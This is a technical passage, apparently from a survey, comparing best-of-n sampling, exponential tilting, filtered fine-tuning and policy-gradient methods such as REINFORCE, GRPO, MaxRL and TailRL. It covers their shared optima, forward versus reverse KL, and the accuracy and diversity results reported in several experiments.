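When rewards are normally distributed, best-of-n gets most of the possible gain at every n, but its distribution moves further from the tilt's as n grows. The tilt's rewards have the same standard deviation as the base model's, while the standard deviation for best-of-100 is only about 0.43 times as large. When rewards have an exponential upper tail, best-of-n gets a smaller share of the possible gain. At a KL of 6.7 nats, which takes about 2,200 draws, it gains 7.3 points, while the tilt gains 9.

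### Long texts

Yang and colleagues prove that best-of-n and the tilt become equivalent, in one sense, as texts grow longer. They make two strong assumptions. The model draws every token independently from the same distribution, and the reward is a sum of fixed per-token rewards. For texts of m tokens, they let n grow as exp(mδ), where δ is a fixed KL per token, and compare best-of-n with the tilt whose total KL is mδ. Then

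KL(best-of-n, tilt) / m → 0

The theorem covers only the KL per token, which is the total KL divided by m, though Yang and colleagues sometimes describe the KL itself as vanishingly small. For roughly normal rewards, the total KL between the two methods grows as about half the logarithm of m. A reader who saw only a few tokens couldn't tell which method had produced them, but the reward of the whole text would give some evidence.

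A two-token example from the paper shows that the two methods can differ for short texts. The base model writes the best token with probability 0.2 at each position, and best-of-2 raises this to 0.334. If the tokens were independent at that probability, both would be the best one 11.2% of the time, but under best-of-2 this happens only 7.8% of the time. The tilt keeps the tokens independent.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the theorem to models with limited memory, where each token can depend on only a fixed number of preceding tokens. That stretch of recent tokens is called a state, and the reward is a sum of scores for adjacent states. The chain of states must be able to reach any state from any other, must not be locked into a cycle, and must start from its long-run distribution. Real language models, however, can use the whole preceding text, and a judgement of whether an argument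 is correct doesn't divide into local scores.

The required number of samples is also unrealistic. At 0.1 nats per token, a 200-token text needs e²⁰, or about 485 million. The theorem doesn't apply if n stays fixed as texts grow longer. A sum of many independent token rewards is approximately normal, so best-of-4 settles at about 91% of the possible gain.

Yang and colleagues also ran numerical checks without the long-text limit. They drew a random base distribution p and a second random distribution s over more than 1,000 outcomes, and used ln s as the reward. For every n up to 1,000, the KL between best-of-n and the tilt was at most 0.01 nats. With fewer than ten outcomes, the KL stayed below 0.5 nats. The choice of reward may account for some of this agreement. If s comes from normalizing uniform random numbers, a common way to draw a random distribution, the shortfalls of ln s from its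 maximum are very nearly exponential, and the two methods are identical when the shortfalls are exactly exponential.

### Measured distances from the frontier

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared best-of-n, PPO and GRPO with the estimated frontier on two tasks. For safety, they used Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. For summarization, they used the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on Reddit posts. They estimated the frontier from 10,000 base-model samples per prompt, although 1,000 gave nearly the same curve. Best-of-n used up to 10,000 draws, and for each training algorithm they tried 13 settings on the safety task and 15 on summarization. The largest gains in reward within the range of the estimated frontier were:

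| | Safety | Summarization |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-n | 2.722 | 0.385 |
| Best GRPO run | 2.117 | 0.282 |
| Best PPO run | 2.084 | 0.214 |

The two highest PPO runs on summarization were very noisy, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues used another run, with a gain of 0.187, for their main comparison.

The near-tie between best-of-n and the limit in this table results partly from how the limit was estimated. As β shrinks, the estimated limit approaches the highest reward among the 10,000 samples, and best-of-10,000 also picks the highest-reward sample out of 10,000. The estimated KL also can't exceed ln 10,000, or 9.21 nats, and the safety frontier ends at 9.14. The true frontier may continue well beyond this point. The comparison at moderate KL is better evidence, and best-of-n lay on or near the curve there too.

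Best-of-n could have fallen further below the tilt. A tilt with one β for all prompts moves furthest from the base model on prompts where rewards vary most, while best-of-n has a similar KL on every prompt. If rewards are normal, with a standard deviation of 1 on half the prompts and 3 on the other half, this difference alone makes best-of-n's gain about 11% smaller than the largest possible gain.

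PPO and GRPO stayed well below the frontier at every KL tested. Some runs levelled off early, so the table's maximum gains aren't all at the same KL. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that this reflects a structural limitation of current reinforcement learning methods. Results from two small models are weak evidence for that. The comparison also favours best-of-n, because it uses the reward model on every new prompt, while a trained model has to generalize from its training prompts. The experiments do show that training can end far from the tilt even though the tilt is the optimum of the objective.

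### Paying per request or once

Suppose training takes as much compute as generating 10 million completions. Best-of-16 generates 15 more completions per request than a fine-tuned model does, so fine-tuning uses less compute overall after about 670,000 requests, or sooner if scoring is counted. That is a small number of requests for a widely used system. For an experiment or a rare, difficult question, best-of-n usually uses less compute, and its draws can run in parallel.

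Best-of-n also lets a developer change the reward or n without retraining. Gui and colleagues point out that it also limits the KL without estimating it. Training with a KL penalty relies on estimates from finite samples, and the optimizer may exploit errors in those estimates. In their experiments, models with similar estimated KL differed greatly in the length of their answers.

Because best-of-n takes a lot of compute per request, Gui and colleagues also train a model to imitate it, so that a single sample comes from approximately the same distribution.

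## Fine-tuning on filtered samples: the conditions for equivalence

A developer can train a model on selected outputs to avoid repeating the selection each time the model is used. In filtered fine-tuning, a program samples completions, discards those that fail a test, and trains the model on the rest as if they were human-written examples. This needs only ordinary supervised training code. Under certain conditions it has the same optimum as reinforcement learning, and a single training step can be identical in the two methods.

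### Supervised training and forward KL

Supervised training raises the log-probability of the training texts. If those texts are an unlimited supply of base-model samples that passed a verifier, they follow the filtered distribution q, and the average loss is

−Σ q(y) ln m(y) = KL(q, m) − Σ q(y) ln q(y)

The last term doesn't depend on the model m, so minimizing the loss is the same as minimizing the forward KL, and both reach their minimum at m = q. With the C-or-D filter from the four-answer example, the best model answers C with probability 0.75 and D with probability 0.25, and its loss is 0.56 nats.

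Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty instead minimizes the reverse KL, KL(m, t), where t is the exponential tilt. As β falls, t approaches q, so for small β the two methods have nearly the same target but measure the distance to it differently. The forward KL is large if the model gives too little probability to some correct completion, while the reverse KL is large if the model puts probability where the target has very little. For a softmax model, KL(q, m) is finite but KL(m, q) is infinite, so supervised training can use the filtered distribution q as its target, but reinforcement learning can only approach q through the tilt.

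### When the optima coincide

Both methods end at the same distribution if their targets match, samples are unlimited, the model can represent the target, and training finds the optimum.

Supervised training on filtered samples and the penalized objective have different targets at any positive β. At β = 0.25, samples from the tilted distribution fail the C-or-D verifier 7% of the time, while samples from the filtered distribution never do. To give supervised training the same target as the penalized objective, the filter would have to keep every passing sample and 1.8% of the failing ones, since exp(−1/0.25) = 0.018.

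Ordinary choices in building a data set also change the target distribution. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) sampled solutions to mathematics and programming problems at a temperature of 0.7, which means dividing the scores by 0.7 before the softmax. If the four answers were single tokens, this temperature would make C 4.8 times as likely as D instead of three times. Removing exact duplicates has the opposite effect. With enough samples, the data set would contain one copy each of C and D, and the trained model would give them equal probability.

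*Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque et al., 2025) gives a general rule for such choices. If a procedure keeps completion y with average probability a(y), the kept samples follow the base model tilted at β = 1 by the reward ln a(y). In the continuous case, keeping the best of four samples makes the top completion eight times as likely to be kept as the median one. Keeping the best two of four makes it only twice as likely, so keeping more samples per prompt moves the training target closer to the base model.

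A limited number of samples can miss correct answers. If eight training samples pass the C-or-D filter, there is a 10% chance that none of them is D, and a model that fits those samples closely will almost never write D. On hard prompts, there may be no correct samples to train on. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, drew 192 base-model samples for each of 100 counting problems and got no correct answer to five of them. Reinforcement learning also needs a correct sample, but it keeps sampling as the model improves, so progress on other problems can help the model produce a correct answer to these.

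The choice of divergence matters if the model can't represent the target. Suppose the base model writes two letters, each "a" or "b" with probability 0.5, and the verifier passes "aa" and "bb". The model being trained chooses its second letter without seeing its first. The best fit under forward KL leaves each letter at 0.5, so the model writes both passing texts but fails half the time, as the base model does. Under the penalized objective, which corresponds to reverse KL, the best model at β = 0.1 writes one of the passing texts 99.99% of the time and almost never writes the other.

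Optimization can also fail to recover an answer that the model has nearly lost. Suppose the parameters are the four softmax scores, and the model passes 20% of the time but gives D a probability of only 0.001. The gradient for supervised training on the filtered distribution raises D's score 45% as fast as C's, while the gradient of the mean reward raises it only 0.5% as fast. A KL penalty also pushes D's score up, but that push, like the reward gradient, is proportional to D's current probability.

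Kruszewski and colleagues argue that the reverse KL causes models trained by reinforcement learning to lose variety. That explanation works only if the model can't represent the tilted distribution or training doesn't find it. A model that matched the tilted distribution exactly would keep all the correct answers in the same proportions as the base model, whichever divergence its training minimized.

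### One step of on-policy training

On-policy training uses samples from the current model, not from an earlier one. Let S be the current model's success rate, Σ m(y) v(y), where v is the verifier's reward, and let ∇ denote the gradient, the list of derivatives with respect to the model's parameters. Since ∇m(y) = m(y) ∇ln m(y),

∇S = Σ m(y) v(y) ∇ln m(y)

The right-hand side is the average of v(y) ∇ln m(y) over the model's own samples. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, estimates this average from N samples. Failing samples have v = 0 and contribute nothing, while each passing sample contributes ∇ln m(y), the supervised training gradient for that text. One supervised step on the passing samples, with the summed gradient divided by N, is therefore the same update as one REINFORCE step with a 0/1 reward.

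Many algorithms subtract a baseline such as the average reward, so that each failed sample contributes a gradient term that lowers its own probability. A constant baseline doesn't change the expected gradient, because ∇ln m(y) averages to zero over the model's own samples. Chaudhry counts learning from failed samples among the advantages of GRPO over filtered fine-tuning. In a single on-policy step, learning from failed samples can help only by reducing noise in the gradient. It can matter more when a program trains repeatedly on the same stored successes.

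The identity also holds for the first step of training on stored base-model samples, because the current model is still the base model. In the four-answer example, the first step of both methods changes the scores of A, B, C and D in the proportions −0.10, −0.06, 0.12 and 0.04. Their later updates differ. Training on the stored samples converges to three parts C to one part D, while training on fresh samples increasingly favours C, as plain gradient ascent did earlier.

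A program can train on fresh samples and still target the filtered distribution if it weights each sample by q(y)/m(y). If C has drifted to 0.89 and D to 0.03, weights of about 0.84 and 7.9 push the model back toward three to one. Kruszewski and colleagues call this method KL-DPG and show that it becomes ordinary filtered fine-tuning if the samples come from the base model. The weights can be very large for rare correct answers, which makes the gradient noisy, so Kruszewski and colleagues cap large weights in their own method, which interpolates between forward and reverse KL.

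*STaR* (Zelikman et al., 2022) gives an early account of the link to reinforcement learning. Its method generates a chain of reasoning for each problem, keeps the chains that lead to the correct answer, and trains on them. The paper describes this as an approximation to a policy gradient, because it takes several gradient steps on each batch and uses greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at every step. Greedy decoding can miss correct answers that the model often samples. In the four-answer example, it would always choose A, which fails the C-or-D verifier, and so would produce no training data, although 20% of ordinary samples pass.

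### Dividing by successes instead of samples

Supervised training code usually averages the loss over the examples it receives. If a program averages the gradient over the passing samples for one prompt instead of dividing by all N samples, it maximizes a different function. For each prompt,

∇ln S = ∇S / S = Σ m(y) v(y) ∇ln m(y) / S

The right-hand side is the average of ∇ln m(y) over passing completions. Following this gradient therefore maximizes the logarithm of the success rate, while REINFORCE maximizes the success rate itself.

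With only one prompt, this changes the size of the steps but not their direction. With many prompts, it changes how much each one counts. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several algorithms maximize the average of some increasing function of S. For REINFORCE the function is S, and for filtering it is close to ln S. For GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, it is close to 2 arcsin √S. The derivative of each function gives the weight on ∇S for a prompt:

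| Success rate | REINFORCE | GRPO, idealized | Average of successes among 16 samples | Exact logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 100 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 3.3 | 8.1 | 10 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 10.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Suppose a change to a model could raise the success rate from 0.50 to 0.60 on an easy prompt or from 0.01 to 0.05 on a hard one, but not both. Measured by the success rate itself, the gain is larger on the easy prompt, at 0.10 against 0.04. Measured by its logarithm, the gain is much larger on the hard prompt, at 1.61 against 0.18. Under GRPO's function, the gain is also larger on the hard prompt, but only slightly, at 0.25 against 0.20.

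The 16-sample column falls short of the exact logarithm because some batches contain no successes. A program that skips those batches makes an update with probability 1 − (1 − S)ᴺ, and when it does, the expected gradient is ∇ln S. The overall weight is therefore

(1 − (1 − S)ᴺ) / S

For N = 1 this equals 1, the weight in REINFORCE, and as N grows it approaches 1/S. More samples usually only reduce noise, but here they also change the objective. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, build a training method called MaxRL on this result. They also express the logarithm through pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples passes:

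∇ln S = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

REINFORCE keeps only the first term, and averaging over the successes among N samples keeps the first N terms. The later terms matter most on hard prompts, where success is unlikely without many attempts. Davis and Recht describe another way to get the exact logarithm, by sampling until a fixed number of completions pass. At a success rate of 0.01, this takes 100 samples per success on average.

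Tajwar and colleagues checked the derivation on image classification, where they could compute the probability of the correct label and maximize its logarithm directly. With enough samples, MaxRL closely matched direct maximization, while REINFORCE made little progress when its initial success rate was low.

They argue that maximum likelihood is the principled objective for tasks with correct answers and that reinforcement learning became standard only because nobody could differentiate through the sampling. Davis and Recht see no rigorous reason to prefer the logarithm. They point out that it can naturally be read as maximum likelihood only when a question has a single correct answer. Most mathematics problems meet this condition, even though different chains of reasoning can lead to the same final answer, but programming tasks that many programs solve do not. They also note that, for a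 sufficiently expressive model, all of these functions have the same optimum, a success rate of 1 on every prompt. The weights therefore affect the result only when the model has to trade prompts off against one another or training stops before the optimum, and the best choice then has to be found by experiment.

### Prompt weights in a stored data set

If a program draws the same number of base-model samples for each prompt and pools all the passing ones, the loss is, up to constants, a sum over prompts of Z × KL(q, m). Each prompt is therefore weighted by its acceptance rate, so a prompt with a rate of 0.5 counts 50 times as much as one with a rate of 0.01. In Chaudhry's mixed set, the 34 of 100 problems that were hard for the base model supplied only 595 of the 7,961 training samples, or about 7%.

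Singh and colleagues reduced this imbalance by keeping at most 10 solutions per problem. They drew 32 samples for each mathematics problem, so problems with an acceptance rate above about 0.31 usually reached the cap and had equal weight. At the start of training, the gradients for these easier problems are proportional to ∇ln S, as in MaxRL. For harder problems, the number of examples still grows with the acceptance rate, so the gradients are proportional to ∇S, as in REINFORCE. The cap therefore keeps easy problems from dominating but doesn't give hard ones the extra weight they would get from the logarithm.

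### Extending the logarithm to graded rewards

*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora et al., 2026) extends MaxRL to rewards between 0 and 1. Its method, TailRL, treats every threshold on the reward as a separate pass/fail test and maximizes the log-probability of passing, averaged over thresholds. The gradient of this objective is the sum over k of 1/k times the gradient of the mean reward of best-of-k. With a verifier's pass/fail reward, every threshold gives the same test, so TailRL reduces to MaxRL.

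To apply this scheme to the four-answer example, we divide the rewards by 3. The base model exceeds a threshold in the lowest third of the range with probability 0.50, one in the middle third with probability 0.20, and one in the top third with probability 0.05. Each third adds 1/3 divided by that probability to the credit of every answer that exceeds its thresholds. B gets 0.67, C gets 2.33 and D gets 9.00, so D gets 13.5 times as much credit as B, compared with three times under mean reward. The scheme therefore changes how credit is divided among answers to the same prompt as well as among prompts.

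With N samples, TailRL splits one unit of credit at each threshold equally among the samples whose rewards exceed it, so a sample with a much higher reward than the others gets all the credit at the highest thresholds. TailRL spreads the thresholds uniformly, but it could use any other positive weighting, which would be equivalent to applying an increasing transformation to the rewards first. TailRL therefore depends on the gaps between rewards as well as their order, unlike best-of-n, which depends only on their order.

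### Repeated rounds

Many developers repeat the process with samples from the newly trained model. The effect of repetition on the target depends on the selection rule.

An exact pass/fail filter has no further effect after the first round, because every sample from q already passes.

Repeated best-of-n does change the distribution. If each of n outputs is the best of n base-model samples, the best of those outputs is the best of n² base-model samples. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues point out in *BOND* (2024) that k rounds therefore give best-of-nᵏ. Three rounds of best-of-4 have the same target as one round of best-of-64, but each training example takes only four draws. The upper bound on the KL from the original base model rises from 0.64 nats after one round to 1.84 after two and 3.17 after three.

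For the exponential tilt, k rounds divide β by k if each round penalizes the KL from the previous model. If every round instead penalizes the KL from the original base model, the target stays the same, and extra rounds can only bring the model closer to it.

The table shows the pass rate after each round for the C-or-D verifier, assuming that every round of training is perfect:

| Selection rule | Base model | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
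|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact filter | 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Tilt with β = 1, anchored to the last model | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.83 |

C stays three times as likely as D throughout, so real training can change that ratio only by departing from these ideal rules.

### Why repeating a pass/fail filter can still help

In practice, further rounds of filtering can improve a model because the first round never reaches the filtered distribution. If each round moved the model only halfway, to an equal mixture of its current distribution and the filtered one, the pass rate would rise from 0.20 to 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90 over three rounds.

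Training on some prompts can also make correct samples more likely on others. If the base model solves a problem 1% of the time, 32 samples contain at least one correct solution with probability 28%. If training on other problems raises its success rate to 10%, that probability rises to 97% for the next 32 samples. The per-prompt theory leaves this effect out because it treats each prompt's distribution separately.

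The effects of sampling settings can also compound. If a program samples at a temperature of 0.7 in every round, the ratio of C to D rises from 3 to 4.8, then 9.4, then about 25. This helps when the most likely passing answers are also the best ones, but it steadily reduces variety.

Singh and colleagues tested whether extra rounds help only by supplying more data. They fine-tuned PaLM 2-L, a Google model, on competition mathematics for a single round with three times as many samples per problem. The resulting model scored 40.3% on the test problems, compared with 41.0% after two ordinary rounds and 41.9% after three, so more samples from the base model didn't match the gain from sampling improved models. The difference is small, however, and in another test, training on 4,000 questions gave a slightly worse model than training on 2,000, a result they suspected came from variation between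 runs. On programming problems, the second round lowered test performance while training performance kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspected overfitting, because this training set had only 2,342 problems.

Chaudhry also found a modest benefit from repetition: three rounds of filtered fine-tuning closed about 30% of the gap to GRPO.

### Expectation–maximization

Singh and colleagues call their method ReST-EM, because it follows expectation–maximization, a standard statistical procedure for fitting a model with unobserved variables. As in the Bayesian account of the KL penalty, they introduce a yes-or-no event O, whose probability given a completion is proportional to some increasing function f of its reward. The procedure alternates two steps:

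- Expectation: hold the model m fixed and reweight its completions by f(r(y)). With a verifier, this means sampling and filtering.
- Maximization: fit the model to the reweighted distribution by minimizing the forward KL, which is supervised training.

If both steps are exact, a round never lowers the average log-probability of O. With a verifier, that quantity is the average of ln S over prompts, which is also the MaxRL objective. An unrestricted model maximizes this objective in one round, which also explains why an exact filter has no effect the second time.

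With other choices of f, each round changes the target again. If f is the reward, k rounds multiply the base probabilities by r(y)ᵏ. In the four-answer example, the probability of D rises from 0.05 to 0.20 after one round and 0.47 after three. ReST-EM samples from the latest model but starts each round of training from the original one to limit drift. With perfect training, the starting point would make no difference. In a programming test, starting from the original model gave similar results on the training task and better transfer to a second benchmark than continuing from the latest model.

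### Methods by target and divergence

Several earlier methods fit the same scheme. Reward-weighted regression, introduced for robot control by Peters and Schaal (2007), weights each sample by the exponential of its reward. Its target is the same tilted distribution as in KL-penalized reinforcement learning, but it minimizes the forward KL. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, or RFT, from Yuan and colleagues (2023), is a single round of filtering and supervised training. RAFT, from Dong and colleagues (2023), trains in small batches on the highest-reward sample for each prompt, so its target is the best-of-n distribution of the current model.

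Other methods train a model to imitate best-of-n with a single sample. Supervised training on best-of-n outputs has the right optimum, but Gui and colleagues found that it used data inefficiently and improved only marginally on the base model. It discards n − 1 of every n samples. Their method, BoNBoN, also uses the worst sample. In the continuous case, the log ratio of the best sample's probability to the worst one's is larger under best-of-n than under the base model, by an average of

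(n − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))

For n = 8 this difference is 18.15 nats. BoNBoN trains the model toward this known value, so the developer doesn't need to choose β for the comparison between samples.

BOND, the method of Sessa and colleagues, minimizes a weighted sum of the forward and reverse KL to best-of-n. The forward term is supervised training on best-of-n samples, and the reverse term is a policy gradient whose reward depends on how a completion ranks among base-model samples. In a summarization test with n = 8, an equal mixture reduced both divergences, while forward KL alone raised the reward ranks more slowly. BOND also periodically replaces the model that supplies the comparison samples, so repeated rounds with a small n can reach a large effective n. Variational best-of-n, from Amini and colleagues (2024), minimizes only the reverse KL.

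| Method | Target of one round | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| RFT and ReST-EM | Filtered distribution | Forward |
| STaR | Greedy completions that pass | Forward |
| Reward-weighted regression | Exponential tilt | Forward |
| KL-penalized reinforcement learning | Exponential tilt | Reverse |
| RAFT | Best-of-n | Forward |
| BoNBoN | Best-of-n | Forward, plus a best–worst comparison |
| BOND | Best-of-n | Forward and reverse |
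| Variational best-of-n | Best-of-n | Reverse |

Large projects combine these methods. Meta trained its Llama 2 chat models (2023) in several rounds on the highest-scoring of a set of samples, then added PPO in the last stage. For DeepSeek-R1 (2025), DeepSeek sampled from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, kept the correct answers, and fine-tuned the original base model on these and other data. It then ran another stage of reinforcement learning. This filter reweights the model produced by the first stage of reinforcement learning, not the base model. If that stage had made one correct answer far more common than another, the filtered data would carry the imbalance into the fine-tuned model.

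## What trained models reach: accuracy, diversity and distance from the base

Filtered fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can share an optimum, but real training may not reach it because it uses limited samples and stops early. Experiments on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters show how accurate the trained models become, how much diversity they lose and how far they move from the base model.

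### GRPO against filtered fine-tuning on the same prompts

Chaudhry compared the two methods on a synthetic counting task. In a typical problem, the model must take the integers from 3 to 51, keep the multiples of 8, square them, reverse the digits of each result and report the median. Every answer is a single integer, so a program can check it exactly. Both methods trained a small set of parameters added to Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. Chaudhry ran each condition with three random seeds.

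GRPO sampled eight completions per prompt, compared each one's reward with the mean and standard deviation of its group, and ran for 300 steps without a KL penalty. Filtered fine-tuning used correct samples drawn once from the base model. Chaudhry tried nine training settings for each set of filtered data but only one for GRPO, so poor tuning of filtered fine-tuning is unlikely to explain any lead GRPO has.

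The main comparison used 73 prompts that the base model had solved in between one and seven of eight attempts. Greedy accuracy, from picking the likeliest token at every step, is the average over 300 test problems:

| Model | Greedy accuracy | Accuracy of ordinary samples | Solved within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 67.3% | 42.5% | 98.0% |
| Filtered fine-tuning, one round | 66.9% | 51.2% | 95.3% |
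| Filtered fine-tuning, three rounds | 70.1% | 58.5% | 96.7% |
| GRPO | 77.8% | 76.3% | 96.7% |

GRPO led single-round filtered fine-tuning by 10.9 points. It had more samples to learn from (19,200 against 14,016), but it still led by 8.4 and 9.2 points in two other comparisons with equal numbers of samples. Most of its gain came from hard problems. The base model solved 29% of these, GRPO solved 53%, and none of the filtered models solved more than 30%.

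Filtered fine-tuning raised the accuracy of ordinary samples, but so did a control run that rewarded any clearly stated final answer, right or wrong. The control's samples were correct 60.3% of the time, so better formatting could account for the whole gain from filtering. Better formatting can't account for GRPO's gain in greedy accuracy, because the control's greedy accuracy was 63.7%, below the base model's.

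Two more rounds of sampling and training recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points. That is a small effect, since running the same model on a different machine changed its accuracy by up to 2.3 points. The other 7.7 points could come from several differences that the experiment doesn't separate. GRPO also learned from failed samples, drew new samples 300 times instead of three, and used a learning rate five times as high.

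GRPO's answers were longer, and more of them hit the 4,352-token limit and were counted as failures. Even if every cut-off answer had counted in favour of filtered fine-tuning and against GRPO, GRPO would still have led by 7.8 points. On a set of longer, harder problems, about a third of GRPO's answers hit the limit, and Chaudhry draws no conclusion from that set.

Earlier studies found much smaller differences between the methods. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong et al., 2025) found that RAFT, which trains only on correct samples, was competitive with GRPO and PPO. *RL in Name Only?* (Samineni et al., 2025) argues that, under the usual modelling assumptions, GRPO reduces to repeated filtered fine-tuning. The version of filtered fine-tuning it tested, which used both correct and incorrect samples, performed about as well as GRPO.

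These findings are compatible with Chaudhry's. Both earlier studies sampled from the current model at every iteration, and in that setting a filtered step and a REINFORCE step are the same update. Xiong and colleagues also used about 860,000 problems, while Chaudhry's models trained on at most 100. The results suggest that the weakness comes from reusing a fixed set of base-model samples, not from training only on successes. A direct test would rerun Chaudhry's task with new filtered samples at every step and a cap on the number of samples per prompt.

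Xiong and colleagues attribute most of GRPO's advantage to its discarding prompts on which every sample fails. Chaudhry tested a related explanation, that GRPO does better because it learns only from prompts with mixed results. If so, choosing such prompts in advance should help filtered fine-tuning, and Chaudhry predicted that it would close most of the gap with GRPO. But the resulting model scored 2.7 points lower than one trained on the full mixed set.

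### Mode-seeking and mass-covering

When a model can't match its target, the choice of divergence determines which errors it makes. Suppose a question has two correct answers and one wrong one, and the target gives them probabilities of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. This target has two peaks. The table compares two imperfect models, similar to ones that Kruszewski and colleagues use as an illustration:

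| Model | Correct answer 1 | Wrong answer | Correct answer 2 | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| Peaked | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

The peaked model has the larger forward KL because it gives little probability to the second correct answer, which has nearly half of the target's probability. Minimizing forward KL is called mass-covering because it makes the model cover both correct answers, even if the model also gives wrong ones.

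The spread-out model gives the wrong answer 34 times as often as the target does, so it has the larger reverse KL. Minimizing the reverse KL is called mode-seeking, because the model can settle on one peak at little cost. (A mode is a peak of a distribution.)

Kruszewski and colleagues train models with a family of divergences that runs from one to the other. For a model m and the filtered base distribution q, the divergence is

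D_α(m, q) = [1 − Σ m(y)^α q(y)^(1−α)] / [α(1 − α)]

It approaches the forward KL as α approaches 0 and the reverse KL as α approaches 1. They prove that it splits into two parts. If S is the model's success rate and m_pass is the model's distribution over passing completions only, then

D_α(m, q) = (1 − S^α) / [α(1 − α)] + S^α D_α(m_pass, q)

The first part measures how often the model fails, and the second measures how far the proportions of its correct answers differ from the base model's. Near α = 1 the first part becomes very large unless S = 1, so training mainly raises the success rate. At α = 0 both parts matter, and their sum is −ln S + KL(q, m_pass).

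In training, each completion gets a reward of (q/m)^(1−α) − 1, capped at 10. A correct answer that is nine times as likely under q as under the current model gets a reward of 8 at α = 0, 2 at α = 0.5 and about 0.002 at α = 0.999. A wrong answer always gets −1. At α = 0.999, common and rare correct answers therefore get almost the same reward, as they do with an ordinary verifier.

Kruszewski and colleagues tested the method on theorem proving in Lean, a programming language in which software checks every step of a proof. They started from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model already trained to write Lean, used about 10,000 problems for training and kept 200 for testing. The GRPO runs used a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table gives pass@1 and pass@256, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt or in 256:

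| Method | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

The model trained with GRPO was much more reliable than the base model on single attempts, but it solved 11 fewer problems when each model had 256 attempts per problem. The model trained with α = 0.25 also improved on single attempts and solved four more problems than the base, though a difference of four out of 200 could easily be chance. Pass@256 fell from 86.0% to 81.5% between α = 0.96 and α = 0.97, which suggests considerable variation between runs. The overall trend is more convincing than any one figure. As α rises, accuracy goes up and coverage, the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts, goes down.

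### Is the target itself too narrow?

Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that the filtered target preserves diversity and that training with the mode-seeking divergence loses it. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues (2025) argue instead that the usual objective often has a single-peaked target, so even perfect training would give little diversity.

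Their argument follows from the exponential tilt t. For two completions y₁ and y₂,

t(y₁) / t(y₂) = [p(y₁) / p(y₂)] × exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β )

If β is 0.001, a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the ratio between two answers' probabilities by about 22,000, so the slightly better answer gets nearly all the probability. If two correct answers have equal rewards and the base model writes one a thousand times less often than the other, that answer remains a thousand times rarer at every β.

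GX-Chen and colleagues change the target by giving rarer good answers a higher reward. In the four-answer example with the C-or-D verifier and β = 0.1, D is a third as likely as C under the tilt. Adding 0.1 × ln 3, or about 0.11, to D's reward makes the two equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues report that this kind of adjustment improved both quality and diversity in language models and in models that generate molecules.

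The two papers use "forward" and "reverse" differently. Kruszewski and colleagues vary how training measures the distance from the model to a fixed target. GX-Chen and colleagues vary the penalty for diverging from the base model, which changes the target. Their finding that a forward KL penalty doesn't guarantee diversity is therefore consistent with the Lean results.

GRPO must have solved fewer Lean problems than the base model because it failed to reach its target, not because the target was narrow. With a verifier, the tilted target has a higher pass rate than the base model on every problem that the base sometimes solves and sometimes fails, so a model that matched the target would do at least as well as the base for any number of attempts. GX-Chen and colleagues' explanation works better where rewards differ slightly between good answers, as with a learned reward model. It also explains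 why training doesn't make rare correct solutions as common as familiar ones.

The run with β = 0.1 also ended far from its optimum. At that β, the tilt multiplies the odds of passing by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the tilted model would solve 99% of the time a problem that the base model solves once in 256 attempts. A model that matched the tilt on the test problems would have a pass@1 of roughly 86%, but the trained model reached 60.7%. Some of this shortfall is a failure to generalize, because the test problems weren't in the training data. Still, the gap is so large that the optimum alone can't explain the trained model's behaviour.

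A researcher could distinguish the two accounts by filtering the base model's proofs for correctness and comparing their variety with that of GRPO's correct proofs. If the filtered proofs were just as repetitive, the target would explain the repetition, but if they were more varied, training would have lost some of the target's variety. Kruszewski and colleagues report that GRPO reduced the entropy of the lemmas used in proofs from 4.14 to 2.60, while training with α = 0.25 left it at 3.87. But their measure covers all attempted proofs, so it would also fall if GRPO merely stopped trying lemmas that never worked.

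Coverage changed when Kruszewski and colleagues varied the divergence, set by α, and kept the target fixed. This is good evidence that the divergence matters, although α also changes the course of training. They suggest raising α gradually during a run. If the final model kept more diversity than one trained at high α throughout, the result would depend on the path of training as well as its optimum.

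Chaudhry's results don't fully fit the divergence account. Filtered fine-tuning minimizes the forward KL, which should preserve coverage, but its models solved no more problems in 64 attempts than GRPO's did. The differences are only one or two problems, and a finite set of samples may miss rare solutions.

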